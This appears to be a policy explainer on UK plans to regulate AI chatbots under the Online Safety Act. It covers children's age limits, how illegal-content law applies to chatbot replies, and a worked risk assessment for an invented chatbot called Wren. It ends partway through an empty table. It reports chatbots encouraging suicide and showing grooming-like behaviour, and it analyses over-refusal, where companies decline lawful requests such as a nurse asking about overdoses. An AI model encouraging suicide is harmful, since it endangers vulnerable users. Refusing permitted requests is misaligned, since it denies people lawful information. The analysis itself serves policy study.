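The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers make regulations requiring providers of specified internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to a whole service or to particular features. Ministers set the age limit. According to Winston Taylor, they could, for example, require providers to limit how long or at what times of day children use a service, and to restrict contact with strangers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

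Unlike section 216A, section 214A is not limited to illegal content and crime, so ministers could use it to restrict features that encourage a child to become dependent on a chatbot.

The section mainly lets ministers keep children away from a service or feature, rather than set standards for its answers. It is therefore well suited to keeping under-18s out of a sexual role-play feature, but less suited to improving the mental health advice that a chatbot gives to a 15-year-old.

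The Act also lets ministers change the age of digital consent to any age from 13 to 16. They could set different ages for different services, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* points out that this could include a separate age for chatbots.

The Act required ministers to publish a progress statement within three months of Royal Assent, by late July 2026, and to lay the first regulations within 12 months of that statement. If they missed the second deadline, they would have to explain why and would get another six months. They published the statement in June and laid the first regulations, which are about social media, in December. The deadline applies only to the first regulations, so it puts no further pressure on ministers to make rules for chatbots.

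### What the government decided

Kendall announced the main decisions on 15 June and added others in July, shortly before Burnham replaced Starmer. Burnham's government has kept the social media ban and set a start date for it.

| Subject | Decision | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media accounts | Ban for under-16s from 26 May 2027 | Regulations laid before Parliament |
| Chatbots whose main purpose is sexual relationships | Ban for under-18s | Promised |
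| Sexually explicit features on general-purpose chatbots | Users must prove they are over 18 | Promised |
| Other use of general-purpose chatbots | No minimum age, but regular breaks for under-18s | Breaks promised, with no length or frequency set |
| Harmful mental health advice from chatbots | Stronger action, possibly including bans on certain services for children | No measure chosen |
| VPNs | No ban and no age checks | Under review |
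| Age of digital consent | Stays at 13 for now | Under review |

The social media ban will apply to platforms on which users can see one another's content, if they meet one of two further conditions. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the platform must either have an infinite feed, or have persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, and make it easy to interact with other users. The department expects the ban to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the full list in May, and Irish Legal News' *UK government announces social media ban for under 16s* puts the number of platforms at up to 200.

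A standalone chatbot does not meet this test, because its users cannot see one another's content. The ban will stop under-16s from holding an X account, which they would need to ask Grok for an image in a public thread, but it does not cover the separate Grok app. Sites where users publish chatbot characters are harder to classify, though one with an endless feed of other people's characters might qualify.

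The Online Safety Act's age checks for pornography do not apply to text, so a chatbot that only writes sexual messages can fall outside them. The planned rules would cover sexual role-play in text. They would also bar under-18s from "romantic companion" apps, but a 15-year-old could still use ChatGPT for homework.

Mandatory breaks are meant to prevent long conversations and emotional attachment. An expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be. The government tested limits on social media with about 300 teenagers over four weeks, and many reported better sleep and concentration. The trial did not test breaks from chatbots. A short break may do little for a lonely child who returns to the same chatbot ten minutes later.

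Breaks for under-18s are also hard to reconcile with the promise not to put general-purpose chatbots behind an age check, because a company that gives breaks only to children has to know or estimate which of its users are children. It could avoid this by giving everyone breaks, but adults might resent them. The July response does not state which approach the government prefers, though it exempts chatbots typically used in business or customer service.

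The government has promised action on mental health but has not chosen a measure. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. A general-purpose chatbot may make no such claim, even if teenagers regularly confide in it.

It is unclear when children will get any of these protections. In June, the government said it intended to lay further regulations within a year. In December, DCMS promised more by May 2027, but its list covers contact with strangers, livestreaming, default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds, and feeds that people can use without an account. Chatbots are not on the list. The government has not dropped the plans, however. Its fact sheet, updated in September, has a section on how mandatory breaks will work.

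### How children use chatbots

Ofcom published research on 24 November 2026 under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily, and more than half used them for homework or hobbies.

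Far fewer, 9% of users aged 8 to 17, had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. In an earlier Ofcom survey, reported by DIGIT, 11% of children in the same age group had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The questions differed and the 9% covers only children who use chatbots, so the two results do not show that companionship is becoming less common.

Other surveys suggest a stronger attachment, but they asked about something slightly different:

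- Internet Matters' *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), from a British online safety organisation, found that 35% of children who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend. Among vulnerable children, the figure was 50%.
- A poll for Vodafone, covered in The Independent's *Third of children who use AI chatbots*, found that 31% of users aged 11 to 16 would describe a chatbot as like a friend. One in five had used one for help with worries and anxieties.

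These figures don't estimate how many children depend on a chatbot, because a child can find one friendly while using it for schoolwork. The children most at risk are probably a much smaller group. In the Internet Matters survey, 12% of users said they talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. That is fewer than 100 children, since Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are* gives the sample as 1,000 children, 64% of whom used chatbots.

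These surveys measure use and feelings, so they cannot show whether chatbots make children lonelier or lonely children seek out chatbots. The government's progress statement relies for evidence of harm largely on organisations that have studied chatbots' behaviour, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Common Sense Media. It cites them for "grooming-like behaviour" on companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Their work is good evidence that safeguards fail, but not of how often children encounter such behaviour. The statement describes the evidence on children's development and critical thinking as inconclusive.

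A conversation with a chatbot may affect children differently from a web page. The progress statement includes an account from Childline, a helpline for children, based on a 13-year-old girl who talked to chatbot characters that became sexual. She had seen more explicit material online, but said "roleplaying about it feels more real". Childline changes details to protect children's identities, so these may not be her exact words.

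### Whether chatbots should have a minimum age

The argument for a minimum age is that children should not have to wait for protection until harm is proven, while companies experiment on them. A limit is also easier for parents to explain than a list of forbidden features. It would cover manipulation that nobody has yet thought to ban and would not depend on a company's filters working in every conversation. The government accepted similar reasoning for social media. It decided that the platforms' combination of features was too risky for under-16s, even though its expert panel found that the average harm was small.

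General-purpose chatbots have clearer benefits, however. The progress statement quotes Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia, who said that without a chatbot she would "struggle quite a lot". Another 15-year-old used one when a maths teacher's explanation didn't make sense. A minimum age of 16 would take this help away from all under-16s to protect the minority who use chatbots in riskier ways.

Banning children from chatbots would also gain less from changing social norms than banning them from social media. Many teenagers use a social network because their friends do, so if most of them leave, the rest have less reason to stay, but a chatbot is just as useful to a child whose friends have all stopped using it. Children who lost access to a well-known chatbot could switch to an obscure one with weaker safeguards, much as the charities feared would happen with social media.

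The technology trade body techUK argued for rules based on risk. Its *Children Online* (2026) said that decisions about features, AI and age checks would affect children more than a headline minimum age would. techUK's members would benefit from avoiding a ban, but the point is sound for chatbots, since children can use the same service for homework help and sexual role-play.

The government's compromise therefore seems reasonable for sexual content, because regulations can restrict a fairly distinct feature. It is less convincing for emotional dependence. The warm, patient manner that helps make a chatbot a good tutor can also keep a lonely child talking, and regulations cannot easily separate the two.

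Australia, the first country to impose a social media age limit, provides some evidence on whether such limits work. Its law covers much the same platforms as the British plan, and both leave out messaging and gaming services. In June, DSIT acknowledged concerns that companies' compliance remained low. Many children who had been using the platforms still had accounts, and some platforms' age checks had been easy to bypass.

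This is evidence of poor enforcement in the first months, and it does not show whether a well-enforced limit would help children. It also concerns social media, but a minimum age for chatbots would need the same kind of age checks and would probably have the same problems.

*Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports that a platform could escape the ban by dropping the features that trigger it, such as by replacing an infinite feed with a simpler one. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and warned that children would move to smaller, possibly more harmful platforms. But if companies removed addictive features to avoid the ban, that would achieve part of its purpose.

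### Age checks and ways round them

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. A company can ask for a document such as a passport, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from an account's history and activity. The Online Safety Act's existing checks for pornography separate adults from children, but the social media ban requires companies to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. The government admits that identifying specific ages among children is difficult, and in June it asked Ofcom to assess by October which methods would be good enough.

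Adults will also have to prove their age more often. DCMS says many won't need a new check, for instance because they have held an account for more than 16 years or linked a credit card to it. People may be more reluctant to identify themselves to a chatbot than to a photo-sharing site, because they may have told the chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage. Limiting checks to sexual features reduces this problem, since most adults could use a chatbot without being checked.

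Age checks on the device could reduce how much personal information each company collects. Nandy told MPs in September that Apple had introduced age assurance in its operating system earlier in the year (Hansard). She promised a law requiring big technology companies to build protections for children into devices, but it is meant to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images, not to control their use of chatbots.

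The government decided in July not to ban VPNs or require age checks for them. In the full survey, 38% of respondents had chosen more education for children as the top priority, and 34% had chosen restricting children's access to VPNs. The children's charity NSPCC opposed a ban because VPNs help children protect their personal information. Kape Technologies, a VPN company, argued that age checks would harm the privacy of millions of adults who use VPNs legitimately.

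The evidence on how children avoid age checks supports the decision. In research by Internet Matters that DSIT cites, 32% of children admitted bypassing one. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth, used by 13% of those aged 9 to 16, and borrowing someone else's account, used by 9%. A ban on VPNs would not prevent either method. Better age checks would make a false date of birth useless, but a child could still borrow a parent's account that had passed the check.

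Children may rely more on VPNs after May 2027, once simpler ways of avoiding safeguards stop working. The government has asked Ofcom to research how platforms can detect VPN traffic and prevent children from using it to avoid safeguards. The government will also publish guidance for parents, and has promised an update on circumvention within a year of the ban taking effect.

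## Deciding when a chatbot's answer is illegal

The illegal content duties apply only to content that amounts to a criminal offence, and most of the relevant offences depend on what somebody intended, knew or believed. A chatbot has no state of mind in law, so a company has to find a person whose state of mind counts. When a user asks for a child abuse image, that person is usually the user. Finding one is much harder when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to die, because the user is the victim and probably nobody at the company wanted it to happen. Section 216A lets ministers change the test for AI-generated content, but a looser test could lead companies to refuse more lawful requests.

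### What "reasonable grounds to infer" requires

Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content amounts to an offence if it is a crime to use the words or images, to possess or view them, or to publish them. This applies whether or not any of it happens in the UK. Content does not qualify merely because it shows a crime. For example, posting a video of a street attack is not necessarily illegal.

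Companies cannot hold a trial over every item, so section 192, in the Act's *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, gives them a simpler test. A company must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that:

- someone did what the offence prohibits
- that person had the state of mind the offence requires.

The exception is where the company also has reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The company must consider all the relevant information reasonably available to it. What is reasonably available depends partly on the company's size and on whether people or software make the judgement.

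Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains that this threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that a company's judgement has no criminal consequences for the user. But a third party's suspicion that someone is committing an offence is not enough on its own. Most priority offences require a person to have acted intentionally, recklessly, dishonestly or with knowledge of certain facts, and Ofcom cannot waive those requirements.

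Whether a message is illegal often depends on context. A threatening message may be a crime if a stranger sends it and a joke if a friend does. A chatbot company may have more context than a social network, because it can hold both sides of a long conversation. But using that context means analysing private chats, and Ofcom advises companies to process no more personal data than they need.

### Whose state of mind counts when a bot writes the content

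Ofcom says bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences". But under section 59(12), content can amount to an offence even if a bot or other automated tool generated it. Section 192(7) requires companies to consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who controls the bot or, if they do not know who that is, the person who "may be assumed" to control it.

This works well for the bots Ofcom describes, which carry out a predefined task such as posting weather forecasts or sending phishing messages. Whoever set up a phishing bot meant people to fall for the messages. Nobody chooses a chatbot's words in that way. The user writes the prompt, the company trains the model and sets its limits, and another business may have added its own instructions. Any of them could arguably be in control, and section 192 has no test for deciding between them.

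The law firm Winston Taylor points out that section 59(12) covers only the conduct part of an offence. It thinks intent can be attributed to a person more convincingly when a bot follows fixed rules than when an AI model's replies are hard to predict. It also says that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot's actions can be attributed to its provider or user. That is only partly right, because section 192(7) points to whoever controls the bot, although the Act does not specify who that is for a general-purpose chatbot.

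If the possible offender is the company that provides the chatbot, the company would have to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to infer that it had committed a crime itself, which is a rather odd test. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made an organisation guilty of most offences that its senior managers commit while acting within their authority. But a manager who never saw a reply, and whose company tried to prevent replies like it, can hardly have intended it.

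### How section 216A could change the test

On a user-to-user service, section 59(14)(a) limits "illegal content" to regulated user-generated content, which excludes a standalone chatbot's private replies. If ministers put such a chatbot under the user-to-user duties without changing this limit, the duties would cover none of its replies. Section 216A disregards the limit when it defines the illegal AI-generated content that ministers may regulate. The limit still applies to the existing duties, so the regulations would have to remove it there too.

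Ministers can change the Act's provisions on bots, including sections 59(12) and 192(7). They could specify who controls a chatbot, or change what a company must infer about that person.

In the Lords debate on 18 March 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked ministers for an assurance that regulations would "explicitly disapply the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content" (Parallel Parliament). He argued that a bot does not intend harm, "but it can be designed to cause it". He also wanted the regulations to define control across the whole AI supply chain and to make companies share their technical blueprints with Ofcom. Section 216A allows ministers to disapply the intent requirement but does not oblige them to.

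He slightly overstated the current requirement, because companies only have to infer intent, not prove it. But his underlying point is sound, because if no human had the necessary intent, there is none to infer, and a dangerous reply may fall outside the duties.

Simply dropping intent would create a different problem, because intent is often all that separates a crime from a lawful use of the same words. A bank training its staff and a criminal planning to rob people might ask for the same phishing email. Ministers could instead ask whether a person who sent the same reply in the same conversation would probably have committed an offence. They could also make the test depend on whether the company knew, or should have known, that its chatbot was likely to produce such replies. A knowledge test would fit best with a law about how companies design their services, but it would move further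 from the offences Parliament wrote.

A company might challenge any of these changes in court, arguing that a reply nobody intended is not illegal content and so falls outside the power's two purposes. The government could answer that section 216A expressly lets ministers give defined terms a new meaning for AI-generated content. The government's argument seems stronger, but no court has considered it.

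### Four examples

Most of these offences are written for cases where one person does something to another, but in a private chat the person who asked for the content is also its only reader. The table shows how the law of England and Wales applies to four kinds of output.

| Output | Main offences | What a company must infer | Whose state of mind counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic sexual image of a child | Making or possessing an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child | The image is indecent and appears to show a child, and someone knowingly made or possessed it | The user's |
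| A sexualised image of an identifiable adult | Sharing an intimate image without consent; creating or requesting a fake one | The image appears to show her in an intimate state, she did not consent, and the person responsible did not reasonably believe she did | The user's |
| A reply that encourages suicide | Encouraging or assisting suicide | The words could encourage suicide, and someone intended them to | Unclear |
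| Help with a fraud | Fraud by false representation; making or supplying articles for use in fraud | Someone dishonestly intended to make a gain or cause a loss, or knew or intended that the article was for fraud | Usually the user's |

A child abuse image is the most straightforward case because possessing one is a crime, so it can be illegal content even if the user never shows it to anyone. If the user asked for the image, there is little doubt that he knew what it was. Ofcom similarly treats reposted abuse images as illegal, whoever shares them.

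The outcome is less clear if a chatbot produces such an image in response to an innocent request. The law gives a defence to people who receive an abuse image without asking for it and do not keep it for an unreasonable time. On a social network, the image might still be illegal content because another viewer had no defence, but a private chat has no other viewer. Written sexual scenes involving children are also harder to classify. The offences in the table cover only images, so a company would have to consider other laws, such as the one on obscene publications.

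Consent is the main difficulty with the adult's image, because the chatbot may have only a photograph and a request, and the user may be the woman in the picture. To be illegal, the image must also show a person in an intimate state as the law defines it, which a picture of someone in a swimsuit might not.

If the image stays in the chat, section 59 causes a further problem because it covers using, possessing, viewing and publishing content but does not mention creating it. Possessing a fake intimate image of an adult is not an offence, and the user has not yet shared the image. A company could therefore argue that the image does not amount to an offence, even though the user broke the law by asking for it. One answer is that creating an image counts as using it. Ministers could avoid the argument by amending section 59. Once the creation offence is on the Act's priority list, they could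 instead rely on their power over the use of AI services to commit priority offences.

The reply that encourages suicide is the hardest of the four to judge. The offence requires someone to intend to encourage or assist another person's suicide. The user cannot be that someone, because she is the person at risk and suicide is not a crime. A company that knew its chatbot sometimes encouraged suicide might be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for this offence. Under the current wording, such a reply would probably be illegal content only if someone had deliberately made the chatbot behave that way, for example by publishing a character designed to encourage suicide.

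When the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened its consultation, it gave content that encourages or assists suicide as an example of the illegal content chatbots can produce. If the regulations leave the test of intent as it is, they may not cover many of the replies ministers have in mind.

The Act already contains a definition that would avoid the problem of intent. Under the separate duties to protect children, harmful content includes anything that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide", whatever its author intended. Ministers could adapt this wording for AI-generated content, but it would then apply to adults as well, so they would need to allow for fiction, research and frank conversations about suicidal feelings.

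In the fraud example, a user asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank. He knows the message is false, so the chatbot has not deceived him, and he has not yet sent it to anyone. The offence of making or supplying articles for fraud fits better, because an article can be electronic data, but the company would still have to infer how the user planned to use the message. Ofcom suggested in its draft guidance that companies ask whether an article has any possible use other than fraud. A fake bank message might pass that test because a bank could use it for training, but a list of stolen card numbers probably would not.

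The company may not need to decide whether an answer is illegal if ministers copy the existing duty to reduce the risk of a service being used to commit or facilitate priority offences. Ofcom accepts that content can facilitate an offence without being illegal itself, so the company would have to make its chatbot less likely to help fraudsters, whether or not each message was a crime. The duty would do less to prevent suicide, because a chatbot's reply facilitates the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide only if someone intends to commit that offence.

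### Whether companies would refuse lawful requests

Under rules like these, a company would risk more by answering too much than by refusing too much. Ofcom could fine it for failing to deal with illegal content but could not force it to provide lawful content. Ofcom's guidance allows social networks and search engines to prohibit more than the law requires. A chatbot company unsure whether an answer is legal might therefore refuse to help a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a suicidal character.

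In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), a post on his internet law blog, Graham Smith lists "baked-in over-removal" among critics' complaints about the current Act. He argues that people must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them. He applies this to users as well as companies, because a platform that removes a user's post to comply with the Act affects that user's freedom of expression.

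His post does not cover the plans for AI services, but its argument also applies to them. The right to free expression includes receiving information, and much of what people do with chatbots is seek information. Users could not easily predict which questions a chatbot would answer if its answers depended on the company's guess about who controlled it and what that person intended.

A chatbot's refusal to answer may also be harder to challenge than the removal of a post. The Act requires user-to-user services to tell people that they can sue for breach of contract if the service removes their posts against its own terms. Someone whose question a chatbot refuses to answer would have no such claim unless the company had promised an answer.

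A single wrong answer would not necessarily breach duties like the existing ones, because section 10 requires only proportionate measures and systems. Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the original bill through the Lords, said in July 2023 that platforms would not be "penalised for making the wrong calls" on individual items. He had also told peers that platforms did not have to remove content on suspicion alone.

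The Online Safety Act Network, which Lorna Woods advises, built on those assurances in *Ofcom's illegal content judgements guidance*, its response to Ofcom's draft. It argued that Ofcom had concentrated on judging and removing individual posts, when the duties concern how companies design and run their services. It said a company should consider an offence in general terms at the design stage, because the content does not exist yet. It also wanted Ofcom to treat the threshold as a civil one, based on the balance of probabilities.

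This approach suits chatbots particularly well because they generate each reply only when someone asks for it. A company could test how often its chatbot gives suicidal users dangerous encouragement without working out who intended each reply. Rei-Anderson is more doubtful, because chatbots' responses are unpredictable and methods of assessing risk on social media may not work for chatbots.

The final version of Ofcom's guidance goes some way towards the Network's position. It describes the takedown duty as a duty to operate proportionate systems, and says companies can assess risks "on a probabilistic basis". A livestreaming company, for instance, should recognise that people may use its service to create child abuse content, even if it cannot identify a particular illegal stream. But most of the guidance is still about judging individual items, and its flowchart states that illegal content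 "must be removed".

Woods made a related criticism to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026. She said Ofcom's codes had focused on what the Act specifically mentioned, such as effective takedown systems, and suggested that the regulator may have been "at sea" without clearer direction. If she is right, ministers who want Ofcom to look at how companies train and test chatbots should write that into the regulations. Otherwise Ofcom may concentrate on filters that block individual replies.

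A duty about systems lowers the penalty for isolated mistakes, but a system can still refuse too many lawful requests. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 seek illegal content. A filter that stops 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would catch 950 illegal requests and refuse 9,990 lawful ones. Ofcom might consider that filter proportionate for child abuse images, because few people have a lawful reason to ask for anything similar. Wrongful refusals would do much more harm when the subject is suicide, because many of the people refused could be looking for help.

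## The December 2026 proposals and what they would require

On 8 December 2026, the British government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing standalone chatbots and other AI services under the Online Safety Act. It proposed a new category of AI services, which Ofcom would oversee. Providers would have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027, but Ofcom will probably have to write guidance and codes before companies must comply. Judging by earlier stages of the Act, companies might have to start complying between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

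### What the government proposed

The consultation, *AI chatbots: closing gaps and updating the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties*, closes on 26 January 2027. Ministers are asking only how to bring standalone chatbots under the Act, so the government has in effect already decided to do it.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wants views on which services the rules should cover and what companies should have to do. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. According to Reuters, ministers want to reduce harms including fraud, terrorism, sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

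The department's promise about chatbots themselves is slightly weaker than the government's in February. The government said it would make every chatbot provider comply with the illegal content duties. The department now proposes to bring "more chatbots" under the Act, which may just be loose wording but leaves room for exemptions.

A new category would let ministers write duties that suit private conversations, though they would still have to deal with the overlap for chatbots that search the web. The consultation's title refers to "updating" the illegal content duties, so ministers may intend to change the duties themselves as well as which companies they cover.

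AI agents, which are tools that act on a user's behalf, can send emails, fill in forms or buy things. An agent could help a criminal without writing anything illegal, for example by opening dozens of accounts with stolen names and addresses. A duty that covered only illegal content would not cover this, so ministers would also need to use their power over services that facilitate priority offences. Companies would then have to check their agents' actions as well as the text those agents write.

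The department also launched a taskforce on labelling AI content, chaired by Professor John Collomosse. Young people had often asked for labels at events held alongside the earlier children's consultation. The taskforce will make recommendations to the government but cannot require companies to label anything.

### Which services the rules might cover

The table separates what the government has stated from what can be inferred from section 216A and the existing Act.

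| Service | Likely position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbots | In | Stated |
| Image, video and audio generators | In, though ministers may exempt some | Stated that the consultation covers them |
| Tools that act on a user's behalf | In, though ministers may exempt some | Stated that the consultation covers them |
| Chatbots that search the web or let users share content | Already in, but may gain duties over answers the Act does not cover | Inferred |
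| A company's chatbot for its own staff | Out, if ministers copy the existing exemption for internal business tools | Inferred |
| A shop's customer service assistant | Unclear, because the power covers it but allows exemptions | Inferred |
| A model that someone runs offline | Probably out, because it is hard to call it an internet service | Inferred |

When it announced the consultation, the department did not give any thresholds, list any exemptions or estimate the cost to companies. In March, the UK government had said that exemptions and thresholds would keep the regulations "targeted and proportionate".

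The existing rules offer one possible threshold. Ofcom treats a service as large if it has an average of at least 7 million UK users a month, or about 10% of the population. It uses this figure to decide which companies should take extra measures, not which ones have duties. If ministers used it to decide who had duties, they would exempt any companion app with fewer users, even if its conversations were very dangerous.

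Ministers also have to decide who is responsible when one company builds a chatbot on another's model. The company running the chatbot deals with users and sees their complaints, but it usually cannot change the model's training data. The model's developer can change that data, but may know little about how the other company uses the model. Giving every duty to the company running the chatbot would be simple, but it might be unable to fix the most serious faults. Ministers could instead make developers share their safety test results with that company.

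These decisions will largely determine the cost. A large developer that already tests its models would mainly have to extend the tests to more offences and write up the results. A small company using a rented model might have to pay for tests it has never done.

### What the illegal content duties involve

The duties the government has described closely resemble those that sections 9 and 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* already impose on user-to-user services. Ministers may adapt the existing duties instead of copying them, but those sections are the best available guide to what companies would have to do.

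Section 9 requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. A company must consider each kind of priority illegal content separately, then other illegal content, and then the risk of people using its service to commit or facilitate a priority offence. It must also consider who uses the service, the different ways they use it and how severe the harm could be.

The company must also consider whether its design or business model increases the risks. This could matter a great deal for companion chatbots, because a company that earns more when people talk for longer has a financial reason to make its chatbot hard to leave, even for someone in distress.

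Under section 10, the company must take proportionate measures to:

- prevent people from encountering priority illegal content
- reduce the risk of people using the service for priority offences
- reduce the risks of harm that its assessment identified.

A small company can do less than a large one, but it would struggle to justify doing nothing about a serious risk it had identified in its own assessment.

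Section 10 lists areas where a company may need to act, including the design of features and algorithms, users' access to the service, content moderation, user support and staff policies. Most of these would make sense for a chatbot. The company must also explain in its terms of service how it protects people from illegal content, describe any technology it uses to detect such content proactively, and apply the terms consistently.

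Section 7 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* adds duties on reporting, complaints, free expression, privacy and record-keeping. The free expression and privacy duties would be especially important for chatbots, because a company could reduce its risks by refusing lawful requests or reading people's private conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot called Wren, which answers questions and generates images. Wren has 2 million monthly users in the UK. It does not search the web or let users share content, so the company currently has no illegal content duties.

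The government has stated only one part of what follows, that companies would have to assess their risks and take steps to reduce them. The rest applies the existing duties to Wren, using the four steps in Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026). All the figures about Wren are invented.

#### Assessing the risks

The company would first work out which kinds of illegal content Wren might produce. Ofcom lists 17 kinds of priority illegal content for companies to assess, from terrorism to animal cruelty. In spring 2026, Ofcom was consulting on updates to its guidance for two new priority offences, cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm.

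Some kinds may be relevant to a chatbot only because people could misuse it. Wren cannot commit the crime of grooming a child, for example, but an adult could ask it to write messages designed to win a child's trust. The company would have to assess whether Wren could facilitate grooming in this way or others.

Next, the company would estimate how likely each kind of content is and how much harm it could do. Ofcom asks companies to rate each risk as negligible, low, medium or high, taking account of any safeguards already in place. The company might reach these conclusions:

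| Kind of illegal content | How Wren could produce it or help someone else to | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | A user asks for a new image or alters a photograph | High |
| Intimate image abuse | A user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks Wren to undress her | High |
| Encouraging or assisting suicide | Wren agrees with a distressed user during a long conversation | High |
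| Fraud | A user asks for messages that appear to come from a bank | Medium |
| Grooming | An adult asks for help writing to a child | Medium |
| Links to child sexual abuse material | Wren repeats a web address from its training data | Low |

To rate the suicide risk, the company could run 2,000 test conversations in which a simulated user becomes suicidal. Suppose Wren encourages suicide in 12 of them, or 0.6%. If real users have 50,000 such conversations a month, Wren might encourage suicide in about 300. A failure rate that looks small in a test can therefore represent a high risk. Some of these replies might not be illegal content, depending on how ministers deal with the question of intent.

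The company could not test whether Wren can make child abuse images by asking it to, because making such an image is a crime. It could instead check whether Wren can produce both nudity and realistic pictures of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. The Crime and Policing Act will let ministers authorise organisations to do some of this testing more directly.

Wren has a medium or high risk of several kinds of illegal content, so it would be what Ofcom calls a "multi-risk" service. Under the existing codes, such a service has to consider more measures than a low-risk one, even if it has far fewer than 7 million users.

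#### Choosing measures

The existing codes do not set out how Wren's company could make a chatbot safer. In 2024, Ofcom listed measures in its draft codes that would help with generative AI, including naming a person accountable for compliance and having a content moderation function. These would be useful to the company, but it would also need measures for the model itself.

| Measure | What the company could do | Main weakness |
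|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove abuse images, and perhaps all sexual images, before training | The model may still combine harmless things it has learned into something illegal |
| Refusals | Train Wren to decline dangerous requests and to direct suicidal users to help | Users may rephrase a request, and refusals can fail in long conversations |
| Output checks | Use separate software to examine each image or reply before the user sees it | The software will miss some illegal content and block some that is lawful |
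| Reporting routes | Let people report an answer and get a decision | Users who asked for illegal content are unlikely to report it |
| Testing before release | Try to make each new version misbehave, and delay it if the results are too bad | Testers cannot try everything that users will |

The proposals don't explicitly require any of these safeguards, but each is a way to meet duties like those in section 10. The company would probably need several, because they fail in different circumstances. To prevent child abuse images, for instance, it could remove sexual images from the training data, make Wren refuse requests and check each finished picture.

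If the company rented the model from another developer, it could not filter the training data, so it would have to rely more on output checks or switch off image generation. Switching off even a popular feature could be proportionate if the company found no other way to stop Wren from generating images that undress people.

Reporting would probably be less useful than on a social network, where other people can see illegal content and object to it. If a user alters a woman's photograph with Wren, she may never learn that the image exists. The company could not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that Wren was safe, and would have to look for failures itself.

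The company would then need to repeat its tests. Suppose that after further training, Wren encourages suicide in one of 2,000 test conversations. That suggests about 25 dangerous conversations a month instead of 300. But an estimate based on one failure is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 140. The company would need a larger test before it could confidently lower its risk rating.

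#### Keeping records and reviewing them

Wren's company would have to keep a written record of its assessment and the measures it chose. Under the existing Act, a company that does not follow Ofcom's codes must also record its alternative measures and how they meet its duties. If the new duties began before Ofcom had written a code for AI services, every company would have to do this. Wren's company might then have to explain, for example, why it considered a 1% rate of wrongly blocked requests acceptable.

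The company would report the results to its board or a senior manager, but would not have to send them to Ofcom unless Ofcom asked for them. Some large social networks and search engines must send Ofcom their risk assessments and publish summaries, and ministers could extend similar duties to the most widely used chatbots.

Ofcom recommends reviewing the assessment every year. The Act requires a new one before a company makes a significant change to its service, and Ofcom is investigating X over this duty, among others. For Wren, letting users edit photographs of real people would clearly be a significant change. Replacing its underlying model probably would be too, because the new model could fail in ways that the old one did not.

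Smaller updates are harder to classify. Developers may adjust a model every few weeks, and a change meant to make it friendlier could make it more likely to agree with a suicidal user. A full assessment before every update would be slow and expensive, but without checks the company's assessment could soon be out of date. A sensible compromise would be to run a fixed set of safety tests on every update, and carry out a full assessment only if the results worsen or the chatbot gains a new ability. Ofcom could recommend this in a code.

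### What must happen before companies have to comply

After the consultation closes, ministers have to consider the responses, lay draft regulations and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Ofcom would then consult on its guidance and codes, and companies would need time to complete their risk assessments.

Regulations may therefore come into force well before companies have to comply with them. Sections 9 and 10 of the Act came into force on 10 January 2024, but companies had until 16 March 2025 to finish their first risk assessments for illegal content.

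Earlier stages of the Act give some idea of how long this might take:

- Ministers laid the regulations for the social media ban 28 weeks after the children's consultation closed.
- Ministers laid regulations adding new priority offences on 21 October 2025, and peers were asked to approve them on 9 December, seven weeks later, as Hansard's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) records. According to Lewis Silkin's *Happy birthday to the Online Safety Act* (2025), they were to come into force 21 days after ministers made them.
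- Ofcom published its first illegal content codes on 16 December 2024, almost 14 months after the Act received Royal Assent. They came into force three months later, on 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Risk assessment provisions in Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice*.

The table applies these times to the new duties. The faster estimate assumes that ministers and Ofcom each need half as long as before to prepare their documents, but leaves the time for parliamentary approval and risk assessments unchanged.

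| Stage | Time it took before | Completed, on the faster estimate | Completed, at the previous pace |
|---|---|---|---|
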